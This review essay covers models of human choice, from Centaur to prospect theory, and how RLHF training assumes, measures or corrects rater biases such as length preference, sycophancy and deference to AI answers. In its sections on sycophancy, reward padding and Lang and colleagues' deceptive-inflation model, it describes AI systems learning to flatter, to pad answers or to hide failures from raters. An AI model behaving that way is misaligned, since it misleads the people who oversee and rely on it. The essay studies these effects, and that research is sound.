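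Peterson and colleagues recovered several historical theories from the data and found a more accurate one. In the new theory, people have two value curves and two sets of probability weights, and the gambles they face determine which they use. This fits the evidence that estimates of λ change with the questions asked. If the theory is right, a researcher has to know which value curve and weights people will use for unfamiliar gambles in order to predict their choices.

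A commentary in *Science*, quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, notes that decades of research had produced dozens of competing theories of risky choice and little agreement about which was best. Peterson and colleagues' method helps with this problem, but they had to supply the theories whose assumptions the networks relaxed. The commentary therefore overstates the case when it concludes that researchers can outsource the generation of theories to machine learning.

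### Centaur

Later work has tried to cover much more of psychology with a single model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The experiments range from risk-taking and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich, where Binz works. The team rewrote each experiment as text, including the instructions and everything a participant saw and chose. They then made a model called Centaur by further training an existing language model to predict the choices. heise online identifies the existing model as the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

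Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment. Binz and colleagues also tested it on three kinds of experiment outside its training data. One changed the story around a familiar task, another added a third option to a task that usually has two, and the last tested logical reasoning, a subject the training data did not cover. Centaur predicted people's answers better than the language model it was built from in all three. Binz and colleagues also found that the extra training made Centaur's internal activity more similar to human brain activity.

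These tests of transfer are more demanding than predicting how another group will value similar gambles. But Whalen notes in an article for *The Debrief* that most of the participants were educated people in industrialised countries, and Binz told him that other researchers still need to validate the model.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues agree that Centaur predicts choices accurately but find that it behaves unlike people when it has to generate a whole series of choices itself. A model can do well at the first task and badly at the second. Suppose people in an experiment repeat their previous choice 90 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90 per cent of the time if it can see each person's actual previous choice. If it has to generate the choices itself, it will pick the same option every time. Wei Liu and Nai Ding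 changed or removed the instructions in some of the experiments and found that Centaur often still predicted the original answers. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequences of choices rather than on understanding the task.

Many psychologists have a more basic objection, that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. None of its 70 billion parameters stands for loss aversion or present bias, so nobody can look up how large either is or work out what would happen if it were smaller. Centaur can probably also fit a great deal of behaviour that people never show, in which case its good fit is weak evidence of how they think. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict choices, but it matters to someone who wants to correct a bias, because predicting a person's choices does not separate her mistakes from her preferences.

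### Getting a readable model out of a network

Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a tool for building theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. The team first asked another language model to describe in words how people decided, and turned the description into a formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the formula had not. This is more useful than looking at all of the formula's errors, because many of those are noise that no theory could predict. The choices they found suggested that people mix two strategies, adding up all the ratings and following the most reliable expert. A formula combining both strategies predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

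Other teams work with much smaller models. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks with only one to four units on tasks in which people or animals learn which option brings the most reward. The networks often predicted choices better than standard equations of the Rescorla–Wagner type, and they were small enough to plot how each reward changed the next choice. Castro and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write short computer programs that describe such learning. They kept the programs that predicted best, had the language model revise them and repeated the process. The resulting programs predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies better than the best models scientists had written by hand, and a person can read them line by line.

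In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to games. Using over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games, they found that a neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic thinking. They then rebuilt the network around parts of those theories, such as how reliably people choose the better option and how well they anticipate their opponents, and let each part vary from game to game. Both abilities depended heavily on the game's complexity. If that is right, no single value of τ will fit every game, and a better model would predict τ from the game's complexity.

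## What model of human error do training algorithms assume?

Developers who train AI systems on human judgements also need a model of how people choose, because they have to infer the quality of answers from raters' choices. Most use a model with one parameter, which measures how often raters make mistakes. The model has no term for systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

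Developers fit a reward model to raters' picks between pairs of answers, then train the AI system to write answers that get a high score, or reward. To fit the reward model, they need an equation that connects rewards to picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. AI researchers also call it the Boltzmann model, after a similar formula in physics. In it, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

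1 / (1 + e^(−κ × (reward of A − reward of B)))

The rationality coefficient, κ, measures how reliably raters pick the answer with the higher reward. (Many papers write it as β, but it has nothing to do with present bias.) If κ is 0, raters might as well toss a coin. If A's reward is higher by 1, then 73 per cent of raters pick A when κ is 1, and 95 per cent do when κ is 3. The equation is simpler in log odds:

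log odds of picking A = κ × (reward of A − reward of B)

Developers then look for the rewards that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. They add up the logarithm of the probability of every pick and maximise the total. If 57 of 100 raters pick B, for example, the total is

57 × ln(P) + 43 × ln(1 − P)

where P is the probability of picking B according to the model. This is highest when P is 0.57, which with a κ of 1 makes B's reward higher by ln(57/43), or 0.28. Doubling κ and halving every reward would fit equally well, so developers usually just set κ to 1. A popular alternative called direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model but keeps the same equation.

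In Rabin's terms, the Bradley–Terry model is a portable extension of perfectly rational choice, which it approaches as κ grows without limit. But the only human error it adds is noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that a fixed κ treats all raters as equally reliable and their errors as random. Signal detection theory has one parameter for how well a radiologist can tell scans apart and another for her bias towards one answer, but the Bradley–Terry model has no equivalent of the bias parameter.

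The model therefore implies that raters pick the better answer at least half the time, whatever the value of κ. If that were true, developers could correct any error by collecting more picks.

### An answer that wins because it is long

Suppose κ is 1 and answer B is 0.5 worse than answer A, but B is longer, and its length adds 0.8 to the log odds that a rater picks it. The log odds of picking B are then −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so 57 per cent of raters pick the worse answer. A larger panel makes this mistake more certain:

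| Raters | Chance that the majority picks the worse answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 11 | 69% |
| 101 | 93% |
| 1,001 | more than 99.9% |

If length had no effect, only 38 per cent of raters would pick B, and a majority vote of 101 raters would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

A reward model fitted to enough of these picks will score B 0.3 higher than A. A developer who knows only that raters like length can't tell which response is better. If B's extra length adds 0.1 to its score, B is still better by 0.2. If it adds 0.8, A is better by 0.5. The developer needs to know whether the bias is larger or smaller than 0.3.

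If the reward model learns from many such pairs to add 0.8 for length, the AI system can raise its score on other answers by padding them, even when the padding makes them 0.5 worse.

### How much is length worth to a lawyer?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, come close to measuring such a number. They had the AI system Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, varying its instructions to set three levels of quality. Practising lawyers compared the results in pairs and picked the version meant to be better 67 per cent of the time, but that version was also the longer one in 99 per cent of the pairs.

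To separate the effect of quality from that of length, the team kept the excellent answers and replaced the weaker ones with new versions that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs. They had picked the excellent answer 70.3 per cent of the time when it was longer, but picked it 43.7 per cent of the time now that it was shorter.

In log odds, these figures are 0.86 and −0.25. If length helps the longer answer equally in both cases and nothing else changed, then

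quality + length = 0.86

quality − length = −0.25

which gives 0.30 for quality and 0.56 for length. Yang and colleagues do a similar calculation in percentage points, and attribute about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference to length. Their margin of error corresponds to roughly 0.2 to 0.9 in log odds.

Yang and colleagues warn that this may not all be bias. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker answers to a target length may have improved them. In the original comparisons, lawyers were no more likely to pick the longer answer when the difference in length was larger, so they may respond to which answer is longer rather than by how much. If so, a developer correcting for this would subtract a fixed amount, not an amount per word.

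Length may matter less when it is plainly padding. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature: padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model liked them (+0.36). This suggests that a reward model can have stronger biases than the people it is meant to imitate, though the average doesn't show how people felt about padding in particular.

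Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that these biases in reward models come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used data set, raters picked the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer had a list. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. The answers could also differ in other ways, so those with lists may have been better.

### Agreement and confidence

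In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in existing comparison data that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested this in two experiments. People imagined a conversation with an AI system in one and had a live conversation in the other. In both, they rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality than other answers.

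*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people each talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may therefore have chosen it because they preferred pleasant company, rather than because they misjudged the advice.

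It also seems to matter whose views the system agrees with. In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people who compared replies to an opinion attributed to someone else chose the flattering one only about half the time. If this holds more widely, developers who train on users' ratings of their own conversations will end up with more sycophantic models than developers who pay outsiders to judge.

The evidence on confident tone dates from 2023, when Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertive answers were and found that this distorted how many factual errors raters noticed. Most of the biases that researchers expect in raters are directional, like this one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several, including a tendency to agree and giving too much weight to what comes first or last, but doesn't give the size of any. *Rater State Bias in RLHF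 Preference Data* adds lapses in attention and shifts in mood, as a hypothesis to test.

### People who check an AI system's answers

Raters face a harder problem when the AI system knows more than they do, because they have reason to assume it is right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, studies this problem. It is about scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

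In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing 399 of the conversations about factual questions. People who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Those who sent no messages did best. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in a second task about long stories.

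This suggests that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose the model is right 75 per cent of the time, and a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions, regardless of whether the model does. If she defers on the rest, she gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80 per cent right without evaluating any arguments. If the model were right 99 per cent of the time, she would get 99.2 per cent, only 0.2 percentage points more than the model alone. The message counts don't prove that people did this, since they may have asked more about harder questions.

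Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment, which the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes in detail. They gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with two possible answers to each. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. People stated how likely each answer was before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, still below the model's 75 per cent.

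Someone who has no idea of the answer, and knows only that the model is right three times in four, should raise their confidence in the model's answer from 50 to 75 per cent, or by 1.10 in log odds. People moved towards the model's answer by 1.33 on average, by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. The 0.80 figure may understate how far a wrong answer moves people, because the model sometimes switched to the right answer during the conversation.

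Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less (1.07 instead of 1.60) and were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

In the main experiment, people had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their initial beliefs, read an answer from GPT-4 that they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and stated their beliefs again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, before giving a final answer. Half of them also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

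The freelancers with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. They could have done as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time. On average, researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts thought that only 39 per cent of the questions on the list were likely to help a non-expert find GPT-4's mistakes.

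Looking for an error and not finding one is a good reason to trust an answer more, but it can't justify the average rise. Suppose someone is 75 per cent sure of an answer, and research exposes wrong answers three times in ten. She should become 81 per cent sure if she finds nothing, and her confidence should fall to, say, 1 per cent if she finds the error. Averaged over all the wrong answers, her log odds of being right should fall from 1.10 to −0.36. For anyone who weighs evidence correctly, research should lower this average or leave it unchanged.

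The freelancers therefore seem to have made a real error, but it may not have been confirmation bias. Online material about the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong may mislead people too. Separating these explanations would require comparing the freelancers with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people. They also caution that experts might do better, and that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods of oversight.

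### Which of these findings could enter the equation?

A bias can enter the Bradley–Terry equation as an extra term if somebody has measured it in log odds, or in choices that one can convert. Four of the findings meet this condition:

| Finding | Size in log odds | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers pick the longer answer (Yang and colleagues) | 0.56 | Length may bring substance |
| Raters pick the answer with a list (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 0.64 | Answers with lists may be better |
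| Users choose the sycophantic system (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) | 0.88, if the other two systems were equally popular | It may be a preference, not a mistake |
| People move towards a wrong answer (Recchia and colleagues) | 0.80 | It measures belief, not a pick between answers |

Sycophantic answers received 9 per cent higher ratings, but ratings are the wrong unit. Converting them would require knowing how often a difference of that size changes which answer a person picks. For confident tone, only the direction of the effect is known so far. The same is true of a finding in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) that people who thought well of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected when they checked its work.

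The rise in confidence after research is evidence for the kind of bias that Rabin and Schrag model with q, the probability that a person misreads contrary evidence as support. But to estimate q, one would also need to know the strength of the evidence each person found.

### Human judges, AI judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of rewards. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically. For answers that can't be checked this way, Yang and colleagues describe two main kinds of feedback, comparisons and rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, which an AI judge can use to score answers. Developers rarely publish how much of their training relies on each of these, so outsiders can't calculate the human share.

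Rubrics still depend on human judgement, because somebody has to choose the criteria or write the model answer from which an AI system derives them. They may also miss what matters. When Yang and colleagues had lawyers grade answers with rubrics written by experts, the better answer scored higher only 54 per cent of the time.

AI judges have biases of their own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared several with human annotators and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11 percentage points more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them by about 2 points less. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges picked flattering answers 75 to 85 per cent of the time, far more often than people did.

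These biases are easier to measure than people's, because a researcher can ask a machine thousands of questions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) adds a term for length to the log-odds equation and fits it to the choices of reward models. On a test of utilitarian judgement, each extra token (a word or part of one) added between 0.07 and 0.14 to the log-odds, so ten extra tokens would add about as much as length does in the example of the two answers.

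*Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows how to detect a bias without knowing which answer is better. If a judge picks answer A with probability p whatever the order, showing the pair in both orders will produce conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. The judge based on Google's Gemma model gave conflicting verdicts 79 per cent of the time, so noise alone cannot explain its verdicts. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88 per cent of the time would produce the same rate, which is a bias of 2.0 in log odds towards the first answer. Developers could run the same check on human raters.

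## Which biases have been written into training algorithms?

Since 2024, several teams have put ideas from psychology into the mathematics of training. Two methods borrow from prospect theory and aim to satisfy people as they are, including their distortions. Another gives less weight to raters' choices that look biased, and two other models describe what raters see and what they expect.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

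A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is cheaper to collect than a comparison of two answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) for this kind of data. They based it on prospect theory and called the method Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO).

An outcome in KTO is the change in how likely the language model is to give an answer:

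r = ln(probability now / probability before training)

If every token in a 500-token answer becomes 2 per cent more probable, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as probable, and r is 9.9. The reference point, z, is the average r of the answers the model now gives. Then

value of a good answer = G × S(0.1 × (r − z))

value of a bad answer = B × S(0.1 × (z − r))

where G and B are weights, 0.1 is the usual setting for steepness, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the S-shaped curve that also appears in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for each answer is its weight minus its value. With a G of 1 and a z of 0, raising r from 0 to 10 lifts the value of a good answer from 0.50 to 0.73, but the next 10 lifts it only to 0.88.

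| | Prospect theory (1992) | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money won or lost | r |
| Reference point | Usually what the person has now | z |
| Curve | x^0.88 | S-shaped, with flat ends |
| Loss aversion | λ = 2.25 | B/G, which is 1 by default |
| Probability weights | γ = 0.61 for gains, 0.69 for losses | None |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original curve because its exponent made training unstable. They left out probability weights because people never see the full range of answers a model might give.

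Loss aversion also works differently in the two equations. In prospect theory, λ multiplies any outcome below the reference point, whereas B multiplies any answer that people labelled bad. If training accidentally makes a good answer less probable, the change is a loss, but the answer still gets the weight G rather than B. More basically, nobody experiences r. A rater knows whether she liked an answer but never sees how far its probability has moved, so it is hard to say whose gains and losses the curve describes.

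The weights are tuned settings rather than human estimates. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples 1 to 1.5 times as much total weight as the bad ones. If there are ten bad examples for each good one, G should therefore be 10 to 15 times B. With equal numbers of each, a λ of 2.25 would tilt the weights the other way. They trained one model several times on equal numbers of good and bad answers, changing only G:

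| B/G | School maths problems solved | Score on hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| 1.33 | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 0.75 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The setting closest to the 1992 estimate of λ did far worse on the reasoning tasks than a setting with no loss aversion, but slightly better on a programming test. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most tests reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that a higher B may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language. The best weight then depends on what developers want from the system, regardless of how raters feel about losses.

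KTO performed well by the standards of 2024. With equal weights, it solved 53.5 per cent of the maths problems, against 40 per cent for direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same data. In a separate test, human judges preferred its answers to reference answers 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for DPO. Replacing KTO's curve with a straight line cut its score on the reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1 per cent.

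Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO works partly because the flat ends of its curve make training robust to mistakes in the data, though this is only one of the explanations they offer. If a model has become very unlikely to give an answer that someone labelled good, the label may be wrong, and the flat end limits its effect. The human curve doesn't flatten out in this way. Under x^0.88, an extra dollar added to a gain 100 times larger still counts 58 per cent as much. If this explanation is right, KTO works partly because it departs from prospect theory.

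Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that older methods such as DPO succeed partly because they share features of prospect theory. But their definition of a "human-aware" loss function requires little more than a reference point and a curve that never slopes downwards. A function that weights gains more than losses could qualify, so meeting the definition is weak evidence that a loss function resembles human judgement. Developers have continued to use KTO without its psychological rationale. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, adopts the KTO loss and explains the weight only as a constant that keeps the loss from becoming negative.

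### Humanline

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added the probability weights that KTO had left out. They wanted to explain why online training usually works better than offline training. In offline training, a model learns from a fixed set of answers, while in online training it keeps writing new ones for a reward model or a program to score, which takes longer and costs more.

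Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people overweight extreme outcomes and underweight typical ones. A system meant to satisfy people should therefore learn from answers in the proportions that people perceive, and fresh answers come closer to those proportions than old answers from another model. They assumed that the 1992 formula for gambles also applies to how people perceive an AI system's answers, and did not measure that perception.

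For a very small probability p, that formula gives a weight of about p^γ. Someone with a γ of 0.61 treats a one-in-a-million answer as if its chance were about 1 in 4,600. Liu and colleagues show that training can imitate such weights by skipping some tokens at random, at rates that depend on γ. This applies the formula far outside the range it was fitted to, since Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ from chances of 1 per cent or more, and the probability of any particular long answer is many orders of magnitude smaller.

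They then prove that clipping, a standard part of online training, is a special case of a more general version of this rule. Clipping limits a token's influence once its probability has changed by more than a set amount, such as 20 per cent. To get from the general rule to clipping, they let the parameter that stood for γ and a second parameter grow without limit, although γ usually lies between 0 and 1 in people. So clipping belongs to the same mathematical family as human probability weights, but the proof does not show that it matches any actual person's weights.

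Humanline, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, contains no γ. Many training methods compare the model's probability for each token with that of a reference copy, which stays fixed in offline training. Humanline replaces this copy every few steps with a recent version of the model and limits the ratio of the two probabilities to between 0.22 and 4.48. Liu and colleagues chose the limits that gave the best results.

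To test the method, they trained a model with three loss functions, including GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that an AI judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

| Loss function | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

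Humanline closed the gap and, with GRPO, trained the model more than six times as fast as online training. Ethayarajh says in Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined online and humanline training.

These gains are useful, but they reveal little about human perception. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy, which resembles a shifting reference point more than a probability weight, and the rest came from clipping. Humanline also let a small model learn mathematics while sampling new answers 64 times less often, with no loss of accuracy. A program can check those answers, so people's perception of probability should hardly matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may still matter because the model reasons in human language. A simpler explanation is that humanline stops the model from relying on outdated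 comparisons.

Liu and colleagues call the match with online training an empirical regularity rather than a guarantee, and found that it depends on good data. They also accept that prospect theory may not extend to text, but consider it intractable to measure people's perceptions over so many possible answers.

### Giving less weight to picks that look biased

Horter and colleagues treat biases as errors to remove. They let κ, the rationality coefficient, vary from pick to pick. A language model looks at a comparison and estimates D, the probability that the rater's pick reflects a cognitive bias such as anchoring. In their main experiment,

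κ = 1 / (1 + e^(−30 × (0.4 − D)))

This works almost like a switch, with κ falling from 0.95 when D is 0.3 to 0.05 when D is 0.5. Horter and colleagues tried different values and kept 30 and 0.4 because they best separated correct answers from biased ones.

They tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 biases, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. They simulated raters who picked the biased answer three times as often as the unbiased one. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training on these picks with a fixed κ lowered that to less than 2 per cent, while training with the varying κ raised it to 67.6 per cent.

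When κ varies between picks, a minority of them can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose three picks favour the biased answer and one favours the unbiased answer. If κ is 1 for all four, the scores that make these picks most probable put the biased answer ahead by ln(3), or 1.1. If κ is 0.05 for the three biased picks and 0.95 for the unbiased one, those scores put the unbiased answer ahead by 2.5.

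This works only because the two kinds of pick get different values of κ. If the language model only flagged the question as tricky, all four picks would get the same κ, and the biased answer would come out ahead however small κ was. When Horter and colleagues tried a version like this on a smaller set of questions, it gave the unbiased answer 9.4 per cent of the time, no better than a fixed κ. A version that judged only the picks gave the unbiased answer 54.6 per cent of the time.

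A smaller positive κ gives a rater's picks less weight, but it cannot represent a rater who reliably prefers the worse answer, because any positive κ makes her more likely to pick the better one. If she is wrong 90 per cent of the time, reversing her picks would give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, but a κ near zero discards this information. A negative κ would describe her if she preferred worse answers in general. But a rater who likes length picks the worse answer only when it is longer, so the equation needs a separate term for length.

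Once κ depends on the pick, the equation also no longer models how people choose. In the example above, it gives the rater a 92 per cent chance of picking the unbiased answer and a 47 per cent chance of picking the biased one, but she must pick exactly one, so the two should add up to 100 per cent. The equation is better understood as a rule for weighting evidence.

The rule's success depended on how well the language model recognised each bias. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed κ for the 21 biases that the model recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but at most 1 point higher for the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time. Every question had the same three-to-one split, so only the language model's estimates could show which answer deserved the higher score. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with training directly on the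 language model's verdicts, so it is unclear whether the raters' picks added anything. They acknowledge that letting a language model discount what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but argue that their method does so only for errors that psychologists have documented.

### What raters see and what they expect

Raters can also mislead a training algorithm without being biased, because they see only part of what a system did. In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues modelled a rater who forms a belief about what happened from what she can observe:

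log odds of picking A = κ × (reward she expects from A − reward she expects from B)

Suppose an AI agent has to install a program. Success is worth 10 points and failure 0, and a rater who sees no error messages thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the installation worked. The agent can also write a detailed report that proves its success, but doing so takes away 1 point.

| What the agent does | True reward | Reward the rater expects |
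|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and hides the error | 0 | 8 |
| Succeeds without a report | 10 | 8 |
| Succeeds and writes the report | 9 | 9 |

If developers assume that the rater saw everything, training can push the agent to hide its failures and to write reports that are not worth the effort. Lang and colleagues called these problems deceptive inflation and overjustification, and proved that, under certain conditions, training must produce at least one of them. They also showed that developers who know what raters saw and how they interpreted it can sometimes, but not always, work out the true rewards.

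Raters may also judge an action by what they expect the system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual equation but replaces the reward with the quality of the actions shown, given how capable the rater believes the system is. In an earlier model, raters expect the system to behave perfectly after the actions shown.

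Suppose a car can take a cliff road, worth 10 if it drives safely and −100 if it crashes, or a slow road worth 0. The cliff road is the better choice only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11. A rater who thinks the chance is 1 per cent will value the cliff road at 8.9 and prefer it. If the car she is helping to train will actually crash 20 per cent of the time, the road she prefers is worth −12 on average.

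Dandekar and colleagues proved a limit on this damage for a simplified case in which raters make no slips and the system learns exactly what they prefer. The loss can't exceed the rater's error about the value of an action, divided by 1 minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error of 1 causes a loss of at most 20.

They then simulated an agent that crosses a grid with cliffs and sometimes moves at random. In three cases out of four, training went best when the simulated raters knew how often the agent moved at random. When half of its moves were random, the average result was −7.4 with raters who knew this and −8.5 with raters who expected it to be perfect. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10 per cent of the time, which did better with raters who expected perfection.

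Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether expectations affect real people. Before comparing clips of fast and cautious driving, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it crash. The 46 people analysed in the crash group leaned more towards caution than the 46 who saw good driving. For a random pair with one person from each group, the chance that the person from the crash group was more cautious exceeded the chance of the reverse by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

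Dandekar and colleagues found the direction of the effect and measured its size, but they did not ask participants how likely they thought a crash was or fit their equation to the choices. They therefore can't say how much a given change in a rater's beliefs would shift her choices.

### Does better performance show that the psychology is right?

None of these five approaches uses a bias size measured in people. The KTO paper quotes the 1992 estimates of 0.88 and 2.25, but its loss function uses neither. Humanline includes γ in its theory but not in its algorithm. Horter and colleagues tuned their formula on simulated picks, and Lang and colleagues' results are theoretical. The driving study measured people but did not estimate a parameter.

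A model's performance is weak evidence for or against the psychology behind its loss function. A new loss function can improve performance for reasons unrelated to raters, such as making training more stable. KTO's poor results with a B/G of 2 didn't show that raters lack loss aversion, because the tests counted correct answers and nobody measured how raters felt about bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues think that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles. To find out how, researchers would have to fit the equations to raters' own judgements and check whether the fitted values predict new judgements.

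## Can an algorithm learn people's biases from their behaviour?

Experiments to measure raters' biases are slow and expensive, but developers already have records of what raters chose. If an algorithm could work out the biases from those records, developers wouldn't need the experiments. This is difficult because a choice depends on both what a person wants and how well she pursues it, and the records show only the choice.

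### The chess player who loses

Suppose a woman loses a game of chess. She may want to win and be bad at it, or want to lose and be good at it. Watching her play more games may not tell us which. If she beats beginners and loses to masters, she presumably wants to win but has limited skill, but the same results also fit a woman who wants to lose and mistakes good moves for bad ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value she puts on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. At least four pairs fit the chess player:

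| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To win | With limited skill |
| To lose | With the same skill, but backwards |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She makes those moves whatever she wants |

All four predict every move she will make, so watching more games can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible position. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for any archive of records. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, a procedure that picks the right action in the first world 70 per cent of the time will be right in the second at most 30 per cent of the time, however long the archive is.

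When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Since every pair generates the behaviour, a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The last two rows of the table come close to this minimum because they need only that program and a line or two more, such as "value whatever she does at 1 and everything else at 0". The backwards player is about as simple as the ordinary one, because her program needs only two extra minus signs, one for her goals and one for her planner.

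The realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to include the size of each bias. Anchoring, for instance, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so the explanation must specify how much of each price comes from anchoring and how much from taste. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, but do not prove it. Even if it were as short as any other, choosing the shortest explanation would still leave it tied with one in which the person wants the opposite.

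People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help an observer identify what they want. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that he will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. An observer could use a record of her reasoning to tell which explanation is right, provided they knew what each step meant.

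### Three assumptions, tested in mazes

Statisticians say that a parameter is identified if enough data would settle its value. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, considered three assumptions that might make people's goals and biases identifiable:

- A person plans in the same way in similar tasks.
- She is close to rational.
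- The observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

The first is not enough by itself, since the backwards chess player might be backwards in every game. Adding either of the others rules out that possibility. If she plays some games for a prize that she plainly wants, the observer can learn from them how good she is at winning and use this to interpret her other games.

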